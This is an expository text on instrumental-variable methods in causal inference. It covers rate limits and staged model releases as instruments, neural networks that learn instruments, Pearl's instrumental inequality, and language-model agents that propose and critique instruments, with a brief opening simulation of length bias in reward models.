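Fokoué's own simulation of reward hacking uses no templates. A hidden factor affects both the quality and the length of an answer, and human preference depends only on quality. The reward model receives the length and a noisy measure of quality, and ordinary regression gives length a weight of about 0.53. Fokoué removes this weight with double machine learning, which subtracts from each variable the part that the recorded confounders predict.

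In that simulation, length would be a valid instrument for the noisy measure. It correlates with quality through the hidden factor, is unrelated to the measurement error, and has no direct effect on preference. Since preference is twice quality, plus noise, the ratio Cov(length, preference)/Cov(length, noisy measure) equals 2, the correct weight. Real raters often prefer longer answers because of their length, which violates the exclusion condition.

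### Candidates for a real instrument

Companies that run language models already create some random variation in who gets which model. A tutorial on the programming site freeCodeCamp uses rate limits, which cap the number of requests a model will accept, as an instrument. In its simulated data, a gateway (software that sends each query to one of several models) tends to send hard queries to an expensive model, but switches to a cheap one when the expensive model reaches its limit. The limit applied to a random 15 percent of 50,000 queries. The true effect of the expensive model was to raise the rate of completed tasks by 6 percentage points. Ordinary regression estimated 3.3 points, because hard queries fail more often, and two-stage least squares estimated 6.0.

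The compliers are the queries that the gateway would send to the expensive model if no limit applied, whether or not they hit one. The tutorial mistakenly identifies them as the queries that hit the limit. In the first stage, compliers make up 32 percent of all queries. They are harder than average, so the instrumental variable estimate shows whether the expensive model is worth using for the queries it now receives, not what would happen if the gateway sent every query there. The tutorial says that queries that hit the limit resemble the rest. This supports independence, but it does not show that compliers are typical.

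Real rate limits are less random than simulated ones. They apply when traffic is heavy, and at busy times people may ask different things or rate answers differently, as on the academic site's Mondays. An analyst could compare only queries from the same hour, but if the limit is set per customer, heavy users will still hit it more often. The limit may also affect the outcome directly, through a delay or an error message that makes the user give up.

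If a company releases a new model in stages and draws lots to decide which users get it first, early access is an instrument for using the model, much as a low lottery number was for military service. Suppose 60 percent of the early group use the new model, 10 percent of the others reach it through another product, and the early group's average rating is 2 points higher. The estimated effect is 2/(0.6 − 0.1) = 4 points for the users who switched because of early access. The design fails if the company releases the model first to paying customers, or if the early group also gets a new interface.

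The confounding that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe suggests a different kind of instrument. A chat service could show each user a randomly chosen prompt suggestion, which would change some users' questions for reasons unrelated to their expertise. The compliers would be the users who take up the suggestions, and they may differ from the experts who arrive with a question in mind.

Random assignment of raters comes closest to what CAA was meant to do. A developer could tune many copies of a language model, each with a reward model trained on the judgements of a different, randomly chosen group of raters. By chance, some groups would be stricter about insults than others, so the copies would differ in how often they insult people. The raters' strictness could serve as an instrument for estimating the effect of insults on an outcome such as how long users stay with the service.

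This instrument would vary, and random assignment would make it independent of everything else about the copies. Exclusion would be hard to defend, because strict raters may also prefer shorter or more formal answers, which could affect users too. Some raters might be strict about insults to people and relaxed about insults to companies, which would create defiers, as in the example of the two officials who screen applicants. The sample size would be the number of tuned copies, not the number of prompts. With twenty copies and modest differences between groups of raters, the instrument would probably be weak.

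## Instruments found or built by a learned model

Most researchers have no lottery to use as an instrument and cannot run one. Some try to build an instrument from variables already in the data by training a neural network, and others ask a language model to suggest one.

### Splitting the data into confounders and an instrument

*Towards causal effect estimation with learned instrument representations* (Dean, Fields and colleagues, 2026) describes ZNet, a network that tries to extract an instrument from all the recorded data. Its motivating example is a drug that some doctors prescribe more readily than others. Patients often end up with one doctor or another more or less by chance, so the doctor could be an instrument for the drug. The hospital's records may not show who treated whom, but the timing of visits, the choice of tests and the notes may still reflect the doctor's habits.

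Write W for the recorded features. ZNet learns two functions of them: f(W), which should hold the measured confounders, and g(W), which should act as the instrument. Training minimises a weighted sum of four main terms:

- the error in predicting the outcome Y from f(W) and the treatment X;
- the error in predicting X from g(W), which represents relevance;
- the dependence between g(W) and a residual R, which represents exclusion;
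- the dependence between g(W) and f(W), which keeps the two parts separate.

R is the part of Y that another network does not predict from W and X. ZNet measures dependence by squared correlation or by mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. An estimator such as Deep IV then uses g(W) as its instrument.

The third term does little to enforce exclusion. If the other network predicts well, R averages zero at every value of W and X, so it is uncorrelated with every function of W, whether or not that function is a valid instrument. In the four-row example, Y = 5X − 3Z fits every row, so R is zero throughout, even in the version where Z acts on the outcome directly. Mutual information can still detect a link between g(W) and the spread of R, but exclusion does not concern the spread.

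The first term can even work against a valid instrument, because training can reduce that term by putting the instrument into f(W). In the four rows, using Z along with X to predict Y cuts the mean squared error from 1.8 to zero, because X is a collider. For the same reason, *A Practical Introduction to Regression-based Causal Inference in Meteorology (II)* (2025) warns against testing exclusion by checking whether the instrument still correlates with the outcome at a given treatment.

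### ZNet with and without a true instrument

Dean and colleagues took the characteristics of 985 premature infants from a real study and simulated the treatments and outcomes, so they knew the true effects. They created ten data sets for each of 18 designs. The recorded features included a true instrument in some designs, and a hidden grouping of the infants served as the instrument in others. ZNet found both kinds. In one example with three true instruments, its representation predicted each of them, and in another it roughly recovered the five hidden groups.

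The table shows the average error in the estimated effect as a fraction of the true effect. The estimator is Deep IV, except in the column without an instrument, which uses TARNet, a neural network that assumes every confounder is recorded.

| Simulated data | No instrument | Auto IV | ZNet | True instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden confounder, true instrument in the data (12 designs) | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
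| Hidden confounder, no true instrument (4 designs) | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.57 | – |
| No hidden confounder (2 designs) | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 | – |

ZNet beat TARNet by 0.05 when there was a hidden confounder and no true instrument, and by the same amount when there was no hidden confounder. The gain may therefore come from using a different estimator, and it is smaller than the standard errors of about 0.1 in the second row. Even with the true instruments, the average error was 41 percent, so these small data sets are a hard test for any method.

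Dean and colleagues simulated the hidden confounder, so they could also measure its correlation with the learned instrument. In the designs without a true instrument, the correlation on test data was about 0.08 when the confounder did not influence the recorded features, roughly what chance produces in samples this small. When it did influence them, the correlation was 0.30 in the linear design and 0.19 in the nonlinear one. In that linear design, the estimates made with the learned instrument missed the true effect by 131 percent, compared with 138 percent for TARNet.

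A larger test of ZNet used 35,463 heart recordings, again with simulated treatments and outcomes, and with age and sex as the hidden confounders. ZNet's error was 0.13, compared with 0.67 for ordinary regression on a table of features. Yet the learned instrument was not valid, because it had correlations of 0.25 and −0.15 with the two confounders. A neural network without an instrument would have been a fairer comparison than ordinary regression.

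Dean and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees that a learned representation is an instrument, especially when the data contain no true instrument to recover. They advise treating any empirical success with caution.

### An earlier version and a medical one

Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Auto IV*, had already trained one network to represent the instrument and another to represent the confounders, with the two competing for the information in the recorded variables. Their method rewards the instrument for being informative about the treatment and penalises any remaining link with the outcome once the treatment is fixed, which counts against valid instruments for the collider reason above. It has no term for independence from the hidden factors. Instead, Yuan and colleagues assume that every recorded variable is unrelated to those factors, which would make anything computed from the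 recorded variables unrelated to them too.

*Dual Causal Inference* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned instrument to answer questions about medical images. The treatment is the model's combined representation of image and question, and the outcome is the answer. One part of the model adjusts for visible biases, such as phrases that usually accompany a certain answer. The other part handles hidden confounders by computing an instrument and a "confounder" from the same images and questions. The instrument is trained to be informative about the treatment but uninformative about the confounder and the answer. A further network rebuilds the treatment from the instrument alone, and the model uses this rebuilt treatment to answer the question.

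The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three collections of medical questions.

| | VQA-RAD | SLAKE | PathVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 79.4 | 85.1 | 65.1 |
| Xu and colleagues, neither part | 78.3 | 83.0 | 59.9 |
| Adjustment for visible biases only | 80.9 | 85.8 | 63.9 |
| Learned instrument only | 81.4 | 85.2 | 61.1 |
| Both parts | 82.5 | 88.6 | 66.4 |

The full model scored 52.9 percent on a version of SLAKE in which the common answers differ between training and test, compared with 49.2 percent for the best earlier method. This improvement is better evidence of resistance to misleading patterns than the gains on ordinary test sets, but Xu and colleagues do not report how much of it came from the instrument.

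The gains are real, but the causal explanation for them is doubtful. The "hidden" confounder is computed from the recorded images and questions, so it cannot include a patient trait that does not show in them. The last training term also conflicts with the use of an instrument. If the treatment affects the answer, a valid instrument must be related to the answer through the treatment, and an instrument with no such relation gives a Wald ratio of zero. The model must also produce its answers from this instrument. The term probably acts as a mild regulariser, since removing it lowers accuracy by only 0.5 to 1.3 points.

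### What no training term can enforce

Independence concerns an unmeasured factor, but a training loss can use only the recorded data. Suppose the true effect of X in the four rows is 5 instead of 2, and an unmeasured factor H, equal to Z in every row, lowers the outcome by 3 per unit. Then Y = 5X − 3H, and the outcomes are still −5, −3, 5 and 7. Z now violates independence and the Wald ratio of 2 is wrong, but the recorded data are unchanged. Any loss computed from those data is the same in both cases, so training cannot favour the valid instrument.

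A learned instrument is only as trustworthy as the assumption that the recorded variables are unrelated to the hidden factors. In the doctor example this assumption has some support, because patients are matched with doctors partly by chance. But a network free to use the whole record may also pick up how ill a patient seemed, which predicts the prescription just as well and affects recovery directly. Researchers might not notice, because the network outputs only unlabeled numbers, and they cannot judge whether exclusion holds without knowing what the instrument is.

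### What the instrumental inequality can reject

Data can still expose some bad instruments. Pearl (1995), in *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables*, derived a limit that any valid instrument must respect when the treatment is discrete. If all three variables take the values 0 and 1, one of its four conditions is

P(Y = 0, X = 1 | Z = 0) + P(Y = 1, X = 1 | Z = 1) ≤ 1

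The others swap the values of Y or replace X = 1 with X = 0. Each person has one outcome if treated, and by exclusion the instrument does not change it. The first probability covers only people for whom that outcome is 0, and the second only people for whom it is 1. By independence, the mix of people is the same at both values of Z, so the two probabilities are shares of separate parts of one population and cannot add up to more than 1.

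The draft lottery shows how loose this limit is. Among white men born in 1950, 80.7 percent of the ineligible and 64.7 percent of the eligible did not serve. When the outcome is whether a man earns more than the median income of the ineligible men who did not serve, the inequality fails only if more than 92 percent, or fewer than 8 percent, of the eligible men who did not serve earn more than that. Pearl's tighter version, which assumes that there are no defiers, allows any share between 38 and 62 percent. Neither version would detect a direct effect of eligibility that raised one in ten of the eligible men who did not serve above that income.

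The inequality rejects only very bad instruments. If researchers randomised the instrument, a violation means that the instrument affects the outcome directly. If they can rule out a direct effect, for instance because they used a placebo, a violation means that the instrument is related to the hidden factors.

Passing the test does little to confirm that an instrument is valid. According to *Graphical methods for inequality constraints in marginalized DAGs* (2012), the inequality is exact when all three variables are binary, meaning that any data that satisfy it could have come from a valid instrument, but it is insufficient when the instrument takes three values. Even in the binary case, data that pass may have come from an invalid instrument, as the four rows did in two of the three versions.

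Without further assumptions, even this test cannot reject an instrument when the treatment is continuous. Pearl noticed this for the case where all the variables are normally distributed, and conjectured that it holds for every continuous treatment. *Testability of instrument validity under continuous endogenous variables* (Gunsilius, 2018) proved the conjecture for models that put no restriction on how the variables affect one another. The proof relies on extremely discontinuous relations, and the paper also showed that assuming continuity makes the instrument testable again in theory. The treatment in the medical model is a list of continuous numbers, so without such an assumption the data could not reject its instrument.

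Econometricians are still refining these tests. *On the falsification of instrumental variable models for heterogeneous treatment effects* (2026) derives inequalities that can distinguish a failure of exclusion from a failure of assumptions such as monotonicity. Like the earlier tests, these inequalities can reject the assumptions but cannot confirm them.

### Asking a language model for candidates

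Data alone cannot settle whether an instrument is valid, so the case for one needs outside knowledge, and language models are trained on a great deal of text about how schools, markets and governments work. In *Mining Causality*, Han (2024) used GPT-4 to search for instruments without telling it that this was the task. The first prompt, which covers relevance and exclusion, gives the model a role, such as a high school graduate deciding whether to go to college, and asks for forty factors that would influence the decision but affect later earnings only through it. The second covers independence by asking which of these factors are unrelated to ability, personality and school quality.

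GPT-4 returned known instruments, such as distance to the nearest college, and apparently new ones, such as campus crime rates and housing capacity. Some of its justifications were poor. For example, it proposed local unemployment as an instrument for years of schooling, because pupils stay in school longer when jobs are scarce, and its justification was that unemployment does not depend on a pupil's ability. This addresses only independence, and growing up in a depressed area may also lower earnings in ways unrelated to schooling.

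Han also asked a second model to criticize the list. In a fish market example that used weather as the instrument for price, the second model objected that bad weather keeps customers at home. The first model then replaced weather with global climate patterns such as El Niño. The new instrument is less likely to affect customers directly, but Han notes that it is probably weak.

Nine economists rated 70 of the candidates for validity and novelty on scales of 1 to 5. Across six research questions, 21 candidates that they considered novel scored at least as high for validity as the established instruments. This was a low standard, because the established instruments averaged between 2.00 and 3.72 depending on the question, and ten of the 21 belonged to the question with the lowest average, on teenage smoking. The ratings also measure how plausible an instrument seems to economists, and quarter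 of birth seemed plausible in 1991 before later work questioned its validity.

### Agents that propose and criticise instruments

Sheth, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IV Co-Scientist*, built a system that starts from a database and chooses its own questions. Their data came from Gapminder, a collection of more than 500 indicators for countries over time. The agents work in sequence:

1. A filter keeps pairs of variables with a correlation above 0.7 in either direction.
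2. A language model picks the pairs that matter for policy.
3. Another decides which variable is the cause, and the system keeps the pair only if a statistical test agrees. The test checks whether past values of one series help to predict the other.
4. A third suggests five instruments and five possible confounders.
5. Two critics judge each instrument, one on exclusion and one on independence. Both must approve it.
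6. The last agent looks for a variable in the database that can stand in for the instrument.

The critics judge the proposed instrument, but the final step computes the estimate with a substitute. For example, one approved instrument was the state minimum wage, although Gapminder's data are by country. No agent checks whether the substitute is valid.

Before running the whole system, Sheth and colleagues tested whether language models could find instruments already known from the literature. A second model scored how closely each suggestion matched the published instrument, with 1 as the best score.

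| Treatment and outcome | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Military service and earnings | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Education and wages | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Healthcare and mortality | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Housing and crime | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Migration and wages | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Sheth and colleagues then used five questions for which researchers had discredited an instrument, rain in four cases. The five language models proposed the discredited instrument in 21 of 25 attempts. The critics assessed it in all 25 cases, whether or not a model had proposed it. The label on the critics' scores is ambiguous, but under the interpretation that fits the paper's discussion, they rejected the instrument in 16 cases and accepted it in nine.

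### Recall or reasoning?

The first two questions in the table are among the most studied in the literature on instruments, and Sheth and colleagues took the education question from a paper on quarter of birth. A model can name the usual instruments for such questions without working out why they qualify. This could explain the lower scores on less famous questions, though those questions may be harder. It could also explain the rain results, since rain is one of the most common instruments in published work and the criticism of it is more recent.

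Han's comparison of prompts gives more direct evidence. A GPT-5 judge calibrated to the economists' ratings classified 41 to 51 percent of suggestions as established instruments when the prompt defined an instrument and asked for some, and 21 to 23 percent when it used role-play. When asked for its sources after the direct prompt, GPT-4 cited well-known papers on instruments. Telling it to avoid instruments from the literature raised the share of novel suggestions only from 7 to 9 percent, compared with 34 percent for the two-step role-play. The prompts in IV Co-Scientist name the task and ask for instrumental variables, so they resemble the direct prompt, which produced the most recall.

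The critics may also rely on recall, which would lead them to favour instruments that nobody has examined yet. An economist who reviewed their decisions for Sheth and colleagues found the reasoning generally sound, but accepted and rejected instruments often did not differ in validity. The accepted ones tended to be broad and little debated, and the rejected ones specific, often with known criticisms. For the effect of national income on health, the critics rejected historical settler mortality, a famous and much-disputed instrument, but accepted distance to a port, which could affect health through diet or imported disease.

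Sheth and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably score higher. But a stronger model has also memorized more, so a higher score on published instruments might only reflect better recall. Instruments published after a model's training ended would be a better test.

### Why agreement is not proof

New questions have no published answer to check against, so Sheth and colleagues measure consistency. They estimate the effect with two of the proposed instruments and divide the gap between the estimates by the gap between estimates from randomly chosen variables. A score below 1 means that the estimates from the proposed instruments are closer together than those from random variables. The p-value is the share of 2,000 random pairs whose estimates were at least as close. These are the results for GPT-4o.

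| Treatment and outcome | Accepted instruments | First-stage F | Consistency | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National income and health | Distance to port, global commodity prices | 14.3 | 0.515 | 0.072 |
| Income and carbon emissions | Resource endowments, policy reforms, trade | 17.5 | 0.524 | 0.048 |
| Sanitation and child mortality | Groundwater depth, sewerage investment | 11.4 | 0.508 | 0.033 |
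| Poverty and cholesterol | Age cut-off for cash transfers, state minimum wage | 13.4 | 0.532 | 0.051 |
| Female literacy and family size | Female teachers, higher school-leaving age, scholarships for girls | 19.8 | 0.518 | 0.061 |

Estimates from the proposed instruments differed from one another about half as much as estimates from randomly chosen ones, though only two of the five results were significant at the 5 percent level. Randomly chosen instruments are easy to beat because many barely change the treatment, and dividing by a tiny first stage makes their estimates erratic. The smaller differences may therefore mean only that the proposed instruments are stronger.

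The measure has a deeper limit, which appears in a formula that Sheth and colleagues give themselves. The expected squared gap between two estimates is

variance of the first + variance of the second + (bias of the first − bias of the second)²

The score depends only on the difference between the instruments' biases. If the true effect is 2 and both instruments give 5, the gap is zero and the score is perfect. If one gives 2 and the other 5, the score is worse, although one of the estimates is now right. Over-identification tests also miss a bias that the instruments share, and both they and this measure can penalise valid instruments that have different compliers.

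Shared bias is likely here. In the case of sanitation and child mortality, which had the lowest p-value, governments that invest in sewers may also build clinics, and where groundwater is deep, latrines may be easier to dig and the water harder to contaminate. Clinics and cleaner water would each lower child mortality by a route other than sanitation, so both instruments would overstate the benefit of sanitation, and their estimates would agree.

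Suggestions from different language models are not independent, because the models are trained on much the same text. GPT-4o and o3-mini proposed such similar instruments that their results were identical for three of the five questions.

A more informative external check would be to give such a system a question that a randomised experiment has already answered, withhold the answer, and compare the system's estimate with the experimental one. If two instruments had the same flaw, their estimates would agree with each other but differ from the experimental result.
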